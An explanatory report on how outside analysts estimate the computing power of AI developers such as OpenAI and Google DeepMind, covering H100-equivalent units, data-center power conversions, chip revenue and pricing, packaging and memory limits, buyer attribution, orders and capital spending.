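# Estimating AI developers' computing power from spending, chip sales and data centers

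## What outsiders try to estimate, and in what units

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train and run their models on AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Compute is the usual word for what these chips provide, and its basic unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Compute can mean capacity, which is how fast a stock of chips can calculate, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). It can also mean the total number of FLOP that a task such as training a model takes.

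*What you need to know about AI chips*, from the research institute Epoch AI, calls these chips the most important physical input to training and deploying AI. Research also depends on them, because a developer with more compute can try more ideas at once and test them at larger scale. Anyone judging how fast AI research could go would therefore like to know how much compute the leading developers have. Developers seldom publish this, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) mostly infers it from power and spending. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over several years, and it did so in units of electrical power. Its figures, reproduced in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), are about 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025.

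Large computing fleets are hard to hide. The Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, will cost $32 billion and need enough electricity for the population of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Purchases on that scale show up in suppliers' revenue. Construction requires permits, and the cooling equipment is visible in satellite images.

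### Sold, owned, installed, available, used for research

"AI compute" can refer to at least five quantities: the chips that suppliers have sold, the chips that a company owns, the chips that are installed and running, the chips available to one developer, and the share of those that the developer uses for research. These can differ widely. OpenAI, for example, rents nearly all of its chips, so it owns far fewer than it can use. The comparison that follows is for OpenAI at the end of 2025 and uses H100-equivalents (H100e), which express a mixed fleet as a number of Nvidia H100 chips.

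Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that suppliers had by then sold about 20 million H100e worldwide. More than 13 million of these came from Nvidia, OpenAI's main source of chips. The count usually includes a chip once its supplier books the revenue, which happens on delivery to the immediate customer. That customer may be a firm that assembles servers but never runs them. OpenAI hardly appears in such records. The closest thing to a mention is a line in Nvidia's annual report about an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" that accounts for a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in exactly those words, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) identifies it as very likely the company.

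Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave (which rents out AI computing) own most of the chips OpenAI uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented capacity towards the cloud company, not the tenant, so a developer can use a very large number of chips and be counted as owning almost none. Ownership can also be unclear, because outside investors may hold part of a site through a joint venture or a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists to own and finance the asset. Epoch AI assigns these chips to owners without using strict legal or accounting criteria.

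Chips do no computing until they are installed. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, and by the end of the year it had cut this to weeks. Sales grow so quickly that even a short delay makes a large difference to the total in use. Epoch AI estimates that the world's working stock at the end of 2025 was about 16 million H100e if chips go into use one quarter after their sale, and about 12 million if the lag is two quarters. No fixed lag fits every period. Early in 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many installations of Nvidia's new GB200 chips by months, even though the cloud companies had already received the servers.

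OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e available, or 10% to 15% of that working stock. It is debatable whether to count the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, which OpenAI probably cannot switch to research. Epoch AI leaves them out, and including them could make the fleet as much as a quarter larger. The figure also includes rented chips that are idle at any given time.

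Roughly half of the 1.7 million, some 900,000 H100e, went to research and development. The other half went to inference (running finished models), mostly for customers. Epoch AI bases this split on reports of OpenAI's spending, not on a count of chips. Training the models released to the public takes up less than half of the research half, as the title of Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* indicates. Much of the rest goes to experiments that come before the final run.

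People often mistakenly credit a laboratory inside a larger company with all the computing power its parent owns. Google owned around 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, but it rents many of its chips to outside customers, including Anthropic, and uses others for products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million of that total.

### Watts and H100-equivalents

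Power is often the easiest figure to find for a data center, but it can be measured at several levels. Epoch AI starts with the power drawn by the AI chips and adds the rest, using Nvidia's published designs for GB200 systems. At peak load, a server draws 1.53 times as much power as its AI chips because it also contains ordinary processors, storage and the links between them. Switches between servers and other shared equipment multiply that by 1.14, which gives IT power, the peak draw of all the computing equipment. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply IT power by about 1.4, which gives facility power, the peak draw of the whole site. The three factors multiply to 2.44, so the chips account for only about 41% of the site's peak draw.

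Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. Operators normally report an average over a period, but an estimate of capacity needs the ratio at peak load, which is slightly higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (very large data-center owners such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence for a site. Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025. Facility power and IT power are both capacities. Average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI, because of idle time and maintenance.

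The H100 became the yardstick for computing speed because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains. Nvidia's data sheet lists a peak of 3.958 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That speed assumes "sparsity", a shortcut for calculations with many zeros in them, which most AI work does not use. Half of it, 1.979 × 10¹⁵, is one H100e:

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second of each chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

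Google's TPUv7 chip, for example, equals about 2.3 H100e. If a chip doesn't support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed instead.

Suppose now that a permit shows 140 megawatts (MW) of facility power, and that the site has a peak PUE of 1.4. Dividing one by the other leaves 100 MW of IT power. A GB200 takes about 2,090 watts of this, counting its share of the server and the network, so the site has room for about 48,000 of them. Each is worth 2.53 H100e, which makes 121,000 H100e in total. With other chips in the same building the answer changes a great deal, as the wattages and speeds in Epoch AI's models show:

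| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | Chips in 100 MW | H100e in 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 69,000 | 69,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | 115,000 | 75,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 48,000 | 121,000 |

For the same reason, the data center with the most power doesn't necessarily have the most compute. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which it built for Anthropic and equipped with Trainium chips, has the most IT power in Epoch AI's dataset, with 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100e. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has less power but more compute, with 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100e.

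The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's 1.9 GW. For the mixture of older and newer Nvidia chips that Epoch AI infers, a megawatt of IT power corresponds to about 945 H100e, so 1,900 MW comes to 1.8 million H100e, close to the 1.7 million from Epoch AI's full model. Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that OpenAI meant facility power instead. In that case, a PUE of 1.4 would lower the estimate to 1.3 million.

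Chip names can cause errors just as large. Strictly, a GB200 is a module with two B200 processors, so an announcement of 50,000 GB200s could mean 50,000 processors or 100,000. In Epoch AI's experience, industry sources usually mean the smaller number. Epoch AI's figure of 2.53 H100e is for a single processor.

### What H100e leaves out

H100e compares chips only by the peak speed on their data sheets. Nvidia's H200 counts as exactly 1.00 H100e because its peak speed is the same as the H100's. Yet the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and moves data in and out of that memory at 4.8 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. A chip running a language model often spends its time waiting for data, so the H200 is better for that job, but its H100e value doesn't include this advantage.

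Networking matters in a similar way, because large models run across many chips that must exchange results. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this index, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The testing firm Artificial Analysis replays recorded work by coding agents on a real system and counts how many agents the system can serve at once, at an acceptable speed, per megawatt. Such measures are probably a better guide than H100e to how many AI workers a fleet could run.

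The choice of number format matters less. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's peak speed, so most chips' relative speeds are about the same in any format. Epoch AI chose 8-bit because it understands that the major developers now use that format widely for both training and inference.

No training run reaches a chip's peak speed, and the fraction it does reach, called model FLOPs utilization, varies with the chip and the software. The *Accelerator & HBM Model* from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis reports both a peak and an "effective" figure. Epoch AI does not model utilization, so its estimate of 1.7 million H100e for OpenAI is an upper limit on the calculations OpenAI could have done.

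### Who makes the estimates

Epoch AI's first public comparison of the big companies, *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, October 2024), combined Nvidia's total sales with evidence on which customers had bought the chips, and took its figure for Google's TPUs from industry analysts. It also reported H100-equivalents, but based them on 16-bit speed. It estimated what each company owned, counting all of Alphabet as "Google", so its figures are not directly comparable with later estimates of what a laboratory uses.

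Epoch AI has since divided the work among several free datasets. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes the one on chip sales, which covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei and draws on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia numbers and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium. Most of its 90% intervals, the ranges it thinks 90% likely to contain the true value, span about a factor of two. The chip-owners dataset divides those sales among buyers. The data-center dataset instead uses satellite images and permits for 96 sites, which Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026 to hold 46% of the world's working AI compute (90% interval 30% to 79%). The dataset on chip users, released in September 2026, draws on all of these and covers five American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind,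 Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Smaller datasets include Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, which covers company revenue, funding and staff, and one on chip imports, based on customs records.

SemiAnalysis sells its estimates to cloud companies, chip suppliers and investors. Its *Datacenter Industry Model* tracks more than 5,000 facilities through property records, permits, public-records requests and satellite images, and divides OpenAI's and Anthropic's megawatts between training and inference, building by building. Its accelerator model tracks chips from the factory's wafer orders to the number installed by each of more than 60 buyers. This is more detailed than anything Epoch AI publishes, but only paying clients can see most of it. Epoch AI relies heavily on analysts' public work, so its numbers sometimes agree with SemiAnalysis' because they share a source.

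### From dollars, chips and megawatts to research

Outsiders can start an estimate from money, chips or power. Money is the most direct where a developer's cloud bill has leaked. At $2 an hour, one H100e costs $17,520 a year to rent, so $1 billion of annual spending rents about 57,000 of them. For companies that buy their own hardware, estimators start from capital expenditure and work out how much of it went on chips and at what price. To estimate from chips, they take the suppliers' sales, assign the chips to owners, and subtract those not yet installed. To estimate from power, they convert a data center's megawatts to IT power and guess the type of chip.

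All these methods must end with an estimate of the chips available to one developer, and the last step, attributing chips to that developer, is often the weakest. Companies rarely reveal which tenant uses which building, or how a parent company divides its chips. Epoch AI's 90% interval for what Google owned at the end of 2025 is fairly narrow, at 4.3 million to 5.9 million H100e. The interval for the part that Google DeepMind used is proportionally much wider, at 1.0 million to 2.5 million.

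To estimate a developer's research compute, outsiders subtract inference for customers from the compute of its whole fleet. They then separate experiments from final training runs. Satellite images and sales records don't show how the compute is divided, so both steps rely on a handful of spending figures from company accounts and press reports. Any estimate of how many experiments, or how many AI systems working as researchers, the developer could run depends on these figures.

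## Counting AI chips from suppliers' revenue and orders

Chip suppliers rarely say how many AI chips they have sold, but most of them are listed companies and must publish their revenue every quarter. Dividing that revenue by an average price gives an estimate of how many chips they sold. Epoch AI counts Nvidia's chips this way and uses variants of the method for Google's and AMD's. It is harder to find out how much of the revenue came from one type of chip and what the supplier actually received for each.

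### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia reports the revenue of its "Data Center" business in two parts, Compute and Networking. Networking means the cables and switches that connect chips, so chip counts mostly exclude it. Compute revenue was $38.9 billion in the fiscal year to January 2024, $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025, and $111.0 billion in the nine months after that.

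Nvidia's Compute revenue also includes software and its own cloud service, which together brought in about $2 billion in 2024. Epoch AI therefore treats 95% to 99% of Compute revenue as hardware sales. The count still includes the chips used for the cloud service, because Nvidia mostly sells them to other companies and rents them back.

The next step is to divide the hardware revenue among chip generations. Since 2023 most of it has come from Hopper (the H100 and H200) and its successor Blackwell (the B200 and B300, which Nvidia mostly sells in GB200 and GB300 systems). Nvidia doesn't publish a regular breakdown, but its executives disclose much of this on earnings calls. For the quarter to April 2025, they put Blackwell at nearly 70% of data-center compute revenue. The H20, a much slower Hopper chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules, brought in $4.6 billion, or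 about 13%. That leaves roughly 17% for the H100 and H200.

Only then does the price come in. Suppose H100s and H200s brought in $10 billion in one quarter of 2024. Epoch AI puts their average price that year between $25,000 and $32,000. At the lower price Nvidia sold 400,000 chips, and at the higher price about 310,000. The same $10 billion would mean something quite different for other chips:

| Chip | Price range | Chips per $10 billion | H100e per $10 billion |
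|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 (2024) | $25,000–32,000 | 310,000–400,000 | 310,000–400,000 |
| H20 (2024) | $10,000–15,000 | 670,000–1,000,000 | 100,000–150,000 |
| GB200 | $33,000–42,000 | 240,000–300,000 | 600,000–770,000 |

A mistake about the mix of chips can therefore cause a larger error than a mistake about their price. An estimator who credits $1 billion of Blackwell revenue to Hopper will overestimate the number of chips by about a third but underestimate their compute by half.

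Because the prices and revenue shares are uncertain, Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation. A program picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, divides revenue by price, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results gives the 90% interval. For the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI estimated 681,000 H100s and H200s, with an interval of 580,000 to 797,000. Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about a month after calendar quarters, so some of each quarter's sales have to move to the neighboring quarter.

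### Why the price is uncertain

Published prices for the H100 vary widely. CNBC wrote in March 2024 that analysts put the price between $25,000 and $40,000. Six months later the Financial Times quoted SemiAnalysis as saying that Nvidia was selling the chips for $20,000 to $23,000. Public price listings that Epoch AI collected were around $35,000 per chip.

Much of the disagreement over price arises because some figures are for a bare chip and others are for a chip's share of a complete server. In one cost breakdown, a server with eight H100s costs about 38% more than the eight chips alone. Dividing Nvidia's data-center revenue by the server price would be right only if Nvidia sold nothing but complete servers. A 2023 article estimated that Nvidia's own servers made up just 20% of that revenue. Firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the other servers and receive the money for the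 parts Nvidia doesn't supply.

Blackwell chips are harder to price because most are sold in racks of 72. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 rack costs $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, while HSBC estimates $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Nvidia books some of that money as Networking revenue, which the count already excludes, so dividing Compute revenue by the full rack price would undercount the chips. Networking was 18% of data-center revenue in one recent quarter, which is a rough ceiling for its share of a rack. Taking 18% off SemiAnalysis' figures leaves $36,000 to $40,000 per chip. Epoch AI uses $33,000 to $42,000 and calls the extra width "somewhat unprincipled".

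Prices also differ between customers and between versions of a chip. The largest buyers pay perhaps 5% to 10% less than smaller cloud companies. The H200 costs Nvidia about $1,000 more to make than the H100 because of its extra memory, which would add about $4,000 to the price at Nvidia's usual profit margin. Nvidia has never said how many of each it sold. Epoch AI raised its Hopper price estimates to fit a sales total from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, so that total isn't a fully independent test of the model.

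### Google's TPUs

Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, which does the detailed engineering and orders production from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A count of TPUs therefore starts from Broadcom's revenue. In its 2025 fiscal year, Broadcom took in about $20 billion from AI chips and networking equipment, and its executives said that custom chips made up around 65% of this, or $13 billion. Analysts attribute about 90% of the custom chip revenue to Google, which gives roughly $12 billion. Epoch AI gets a similar figure by assuming that Google's payments to Broadcom grew as fast as Google's total capital expenditure.

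TPUs have no list price, so Epoch AI builds one up from the cost of production. It estimates the cost of the logic die (the piece of silicon that does the calculating) from the price of a wafer, the size of the die and the share of dies that work. It then adds memory, packaging, and smaller items such as the circuit board and testing. For the TPUv7 this comes to between $4,600 and $5,500. Broadcom's profit comes on top:

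price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Broadcom doesn't publish its margin on TPUs. Its executives have said that custom chips have a lower margin than the company's average, and the bank UBS estimated 55%. Epoch AI uses a range of 50% to 65%. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at the bottom of that range and about $14,300 at the top, so the margin alone can change the estimated number of chips by more than 40%. Epoch AI's median price for the TPUv7 is $12,000. The Information, a technology news site, reported the same figure, while one research firm had estimated $8,000.

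At $12,000 each, $10 billion buys about 830,000 TPUv7s, the equivalent of 1.9 million H100s. That is almost three times the compute that $10 billion buys in GB200s. Comparing companies by their spending on chips would therefore badly underestimate Google's computing power.

The mix of chip generations also affects estimates of TPU compute. TPU factories tend to switch quickly from one chip to the next, whereas Nvidia sells two generations side by side for several quarters. When Epoch AI built faster switching into its model in January 2026 and slightly lowered the margins it assumed, its estimate of TPU compute rose by 36%, while its estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5%.

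Epoch AI's latest TPU figures are for the third quarter of 2026. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You (2026) found that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, about 65% more than in the previous quarter, while their total compute doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents (H100e). The average compute per TPU therefore rose from about 2.1 H100e to 2.5. A TPUv7 provides 2.3 H100e, so very few of the TPUs shipped can have been older models.

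A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips and networking was $16.7 billion in the fiscal quarter to early August, and it forecast $21.7 billion for the next quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Weighting the two quarters by their overlap with July to September gives about $20 billion for that period. Earlier in the year, Broadcom expected networking to reach 40% of this revenue, and Epoch AI assumed that TPUs were 85% of the rest. Those shares imply that Broadcom sold about $10 billion of TPUs, or 850,000 at $12,000 each.

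The 85% is the least certain of these numbers, and it is becoming harder to estimate. Broadcom is also ramping up custom chips for OpenAI and Meta, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, so less of its custom-chip revenue can safely be attributed to TPUs.

### AMD and Amazon

AMD publishes the revenue of its data-center business, but this includes ordinary server processors as well as its Instinct AI chips. AMD has said that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, which is the firmest number available. For most quarters, Epoch AI has to guess Instinct's share. It puts the share for the second quarter of 2025 at 25% to 40% of $3.24 billion, or between $0.8 billion and $1.3 billion. The MI325X, one of the chips AMD was selling at the time, is estimated to cost $10,000 to $20,000. If AMD had sold nothing else, it would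 have sold between 40,000 and 130,000 chips. A simulation gives a narrower range because it rarely combines the lowest revenue with the highest price.

Revenue is not a useful starting point for counting Amazon's Trainium chips, because Amazon designs them in-house and pays its outside partners relatively little, around $4,000 per Trainium2 in total by SemiAnalysis' estimate. The count comes from one sentence in Amazon's results of February 5, 2026: "Trainium2 is fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed."

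"Landed" could mean delivered or already running, and the number seems to describe early February, not the end of December. These errors would shift the estimate in opposite directions, so Epoch AI keeps 1.4 million as its estimate for the end of 2025 and suggests an uncertainty of about 10%. Before the disclosure, it had estimated 2.5 million, partly from the size of Amazon's data centers. It divides the total over time using SemiAnalysis' estimates of production growth, which give about 300,000 chips in 2024, 450,000 in the first half of 2025 and 650,000 in the second half.

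The dataset also covers the Chinese suppliers Huawei and Cambricon. It leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, Intel's Gaudi and chips from startups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks these together make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that capacity across the major suppliers has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

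### How many chips the supply chain could have made

Chip counts estimated from revenue have to be consistent with what factories can produce. A finished AI chip combines logic dies with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast, expensive memory made mainly by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC joins the two in a packaging process called CoWoS. The supply of dies, HBM and packaging is limited, and outsiders can estimate it without knowing Nvidia's prices.

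Epoch AI works backwards from the chips. For packaging the calculation is:

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × share that survive packaging)

Epoch AI then compares the result with TSMC's capacity, which analysts put at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. This comparison must allow for production time, because TSMC finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before a chip is sold, and the chip goes into packaging about eight weeks before the sale. For memory, Epoch AI compares the value of the HBM in the chips with the whole HBM market, which was about $35 billion in 2025.

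By this estimate, the chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD used about 87% of CoWoS packaging capacity and 90% of all high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only 10% of the most advanced logic wafers. Packaging and memory therefore limit the possible number of AI chips much more tightly than logic wafers do. If the four companies had made 20% more chips than Epoch AI estimates, in the same mix, they would have needed 104% of the packaging and 108% of the memory. The chip estimates can't be much too low unless the supply figures are also too low. The chip estimates could still be too high, because nobody knows how much of the remaining capacity went to other companies and how much stood idle.

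The input that limits chip production changes over time. Around the end of 2024 it was packaging, when the four designers took 98% to 99% of the capacity. TSMC then expanded packaging quickly, and memory became the limit. By the last quarter of 2025, the four designers were taking 97% of the world's HBM. A B300 carries 288 gigabytes, compared with 80 for an H100, so the same supply of memory now goes into far fewer chips.

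Other analysts' estimates are mostly close to Epoch AI's. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, while Epoch AI estimated 187,000. The gap is wider for TPUs in 2025, with JP Morgan estimating 96,000 wafers and Epoch AI 81,000. JP Morgan counts all of Broadcom's wafers together, so its TPU figure may include Meta's chips.

Counting components shows how many chips were made, which can differ from how many were sold. When the US restricted exports of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia was left with an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 of them. Reuters reported that Nvidia also held about 700,000 H200s at the end of that year. Nvidia records unsold chips at their production cost, which Epoch AI puts at $3,480 for an H200. Dividing the value of the inventory by the selling price would therefore count only about one in seven of the chips.

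The same limits are useful for judging forecasts. In June 2026, a leaked survey of suppliers by the bank Mizuho projected that Google's TPU shipments would rise from about 4.3 million in 2026 to 35 million in 2028. *博通大跌之际，这家投行放出“大卫星”* reports that the research firm Counterpoint expected only 15 million custom chips from all the big cloud companies in 2028. One critic wondered whether an AI model had produced the Mizuho forecast by extrapolating a trend line. Google shipped about 2.4 million TPUs in 2025, or around 30 per CoWoS wafer, by Epoch AI's estimate. At that rate, 35 million TPUs would take about 1.2 million wafers, roughly as many as TSMC could package in a year at the capacity analysts expect for the end of 2026. Nvidia would have to rely on packaging capacity that TSMC added after that.

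### Who bought the chips

To estimate who owns the chips Nvidia sells, Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's statements about its customers. Through most of 2025, Nvidia attributed about 50% of its data-center revenue to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia attributed "slightly over 50%" to "hyperscalers", a group that also includes Meta. With Meta included, the earlier share would have been around 60%, so the hyperscalers' share had fallen.

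Analysts have estimated each company's share of the total. Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia both gave Microsoft by far the largest share in 2024, about twice Meta's. Epoch AI adjusts these shares to fit Nvidia's statements and the growth of each company's capital expenditure. It estimates that for most of 2025 Microsoft accounted for 21% of Nvidia's data-center revenue, Meta for about 13%, Amazon and Google for about 9% each, and Oracle for 7% to 8%.

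A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because the hyperscalers pay less. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each of their dollars buys more chips than the average price suggests, by a factor of:

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With *h* at 50% and *d* between 5% and 10%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06. If Nvidia sold a million chips outside China in a quarter, Microsoft's 21% would be about 216,000 to 222,000 chips. The calculation assumes Microsoft buys the same mix of chips as everyone else.

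Better evidence exists for a few smaller owners. CoreWeave disclosed that it had 250,000 Nvidia chips and 360 MW of power at the end of 2024. For 2025 it disclosed only its power, 850 MW. Epoch AI converts this into 497,000 chips, or 781,000 H100e, by assuming that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. Such a fleet would have earned $4.9 billion over the year at typical rental prices and 80% utilization, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. Epoch AI bases its estimate for xAI on the capacity of xAI's Memphis data centers, about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025.

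About a quarter of Nvidia's compute still has no named owner. Much of it probably belongs to dozens of smaller cloud companies. Some is in projects that Nvidia markets as "sovereign AI", meaning computing capacity that governments outside the US promote in their own countries. These projects brought in 15% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025.

Custom chips used to be easy to assign to an owner, since every TPU went to Google and every Trainium to Amazon. Epoch AI used this rule when it found that Google owned more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025. The rule no longer works for TPUs. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all become customers. Some rent the chips through a cloud service and others buy them outright, and Broadcom's revenue doesn't distinguish between the two.

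### Orders, commitments and backlogs

People with contacts in the supply chain can sometimes learn of a change from orders months before it appears in revenue. SemiAnalysis (2025) says it told clients in early August 2025 that TPU orders for 2026 had risen massively because Google was going to sell the chips to other companies. A month later it named Anthropic as a buyer of at least a million. Anthropic and Google confirmed this in October.

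Analysts can misidentify the buyer. In September 2025 Broadcom announced an order of about $10 billion from a new customer, which Counterpoint Research believed was OpenAI. In December Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts on a call that the customer was Anthropic (SiliconANGLE, 2025). At $12,000 per TPUv7, $10 billion would buy 1.9 million H100e, more than all the computing power OpenAI had available at the end of that year. The order covers fewer chips if it was for complete racks, but even then the mistake would have badly distorted any comparison of the two developers.

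Announcements also differ in how binding they are, and only the orders Broadcom has received are close to being chips. MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* records several deals that Tan listed in June 2026. Meta expected to deploy 3 GW of its own chips by the end of 2028 but had ordered only the first gigawatt, with deliveries starting in the second half of 2027. OpenAI had agreed on 10 GW by 2029, of which 1.3 GW was a contractual commitment for 2027. Anthropic was to get access to another 5 GW of TPUs from 2027. Two other customers had placed purchase orders for $6 billion.

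Backlogs are an even less direct measure of chip numbers. Google's cloud business had a backlog of $514 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Customers have agreed to pay this money for cloud services, and it becomes revenue as new data centers open. Anthropic has roughly $400 billion of compute commitments tied to TPUs, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, which cites Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The same future chips may appear in Anthropic's commitments, Google's backlog and Broadcom's orders, so adding these up could count them several times.

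Press reports of individual orders are worth checking against known prices. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200s for the Stargate site in Abilene. That is $100,000 per chip, about twice the going rate even when networking is included. Epoch AI suspects that the sum covered a later expansion or other equipment. Not all of the 400,000 chips were in place by April 2026.

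Customers also cancel, reduce or postpone orders. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks by January 2025, but canceled or postponed some orders when the racks overheated. In November 2026 the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo said Google had cut its planned 2027 shipments of one Broadcom-designed TPU series by about a million, according to Sina's *郭明錤：谷歌已削减了2027年博通设计的TPU 8i系列出货量约100万台* (2026). An estimate based on the original plan would include about a million chips that Broadcom may never make.

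A supplier's forecast for the coming quarter is usually safer to rely on than any of this, since most of the chips are already in production. Epoch AI used one from Broadcom to estimate TPU shipments in early 2026 at 441,000, with an interval of 261,000 to 628,000 because prices and the mix of chips were uncertain. Such forecasts can also be deliberately cautious. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that Tan told analysts in September 2026, "We can ship significantly more." He had held the forecast back partly because he wasn't sure that customers' data centers would be ready for the chips.

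## Turning capital spending into computing capacity

The largest buyers of AI chips are listed companies too, so an estimate can also start from their accounts. Estimators take a company's capital expenditure (capex), the money it spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers, and divide it by the typical cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity. They then work out how many chips that much power could run. The hard part is determining how much of the spending was for AI and when the equipment started running.

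### How a purchase moves through the accounts

Suppose Google orders $1 billion of servers for a data center that is still under construction. At first the order appears only in the notes to the accounts, among the purchase commitments, which are contracts for future purchases. When the servers arrive and Google pays for them, the $1 billion becomes capex. Until the servers are ready to use, they count as construction in progress on the balance sheet, together with the unfinished building. Once they are ready, Google depreciates them, spreading their cost over the years it expects to use them. This is generally six years for servers, so the order would add about $42 million to depreciation each quarter.

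Purchase commitments are the earliest sign of new capacity, but it is hard to estimate from them how many chips a company will buy. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had $924 billion in commitments at the end of September 2026, more than four times its planned capital spending for the year. The commitments cover electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers, and Alphabet's extend past 2031 (Rijo 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

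Construction in progress helps to separate money spent from capacity that is ready:

assets put into use ≈ capex − increase in construction in progress

If a company spends $50 billion in a quarter while its construction in progress rises from $60 billion to $75 billion, it has put about $35 billion of assets into use. That $35 billion still includes offices, warehouses and ordinary servers.

Depreciation can serve as a rough check. Alphabet's capex in the third quarter of 2026 was 114% higher than a year earlier, but its depreciation rose only 49%, from $5.6 billion to $8.4 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). If servers accounted for the whole increase in depreciation, it would represent about $66 billion of additional servers in use. Alphabet's capex over those four quarters was $160 billion, of which servers and networking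 probably made up around $100 billion. Some of the gap is probably equipment that wasn't running yet. The rest may be due to old servers reaching the end of their six-year depreciation period, which also holds depreciation down.

Some leases also count as capex. Under US accounting rules, a lease that covers most of a building's useful life is usually a finance lease, which a company records much as if it had borrowed money to buy the building. Microsoft includes the value of a finance lease in its capex when the lease starts, although the payments continue for years. Of Microsoft's $41 billion of capex in the quarter to June 2026, $5.6 billion was finance leases, mostly for large data-center sites. Other leases, called operating leases, don't count as capex.

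How a company classifies its leases can change its capex without changing what it builds. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) told analysts that it was extending the estimated useful life of its data centers from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so more of Microsoft's future leases will be operating leases. Microsoft adjusted its 2026 capex forecast to about $175 billion for this reason alone, and said its investment plans were otherwise unchanged.

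### What the companies spent in 2026

Four companies account for most of the spending. The table uses their latest earnings statements, most of which Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compiled:

| Company | Capex, July–September 2026 | Growth in a year | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | 118% | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | 114% | $195–205 billion |
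| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | 30% | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | 80% | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | 84% | $720–740 billion |

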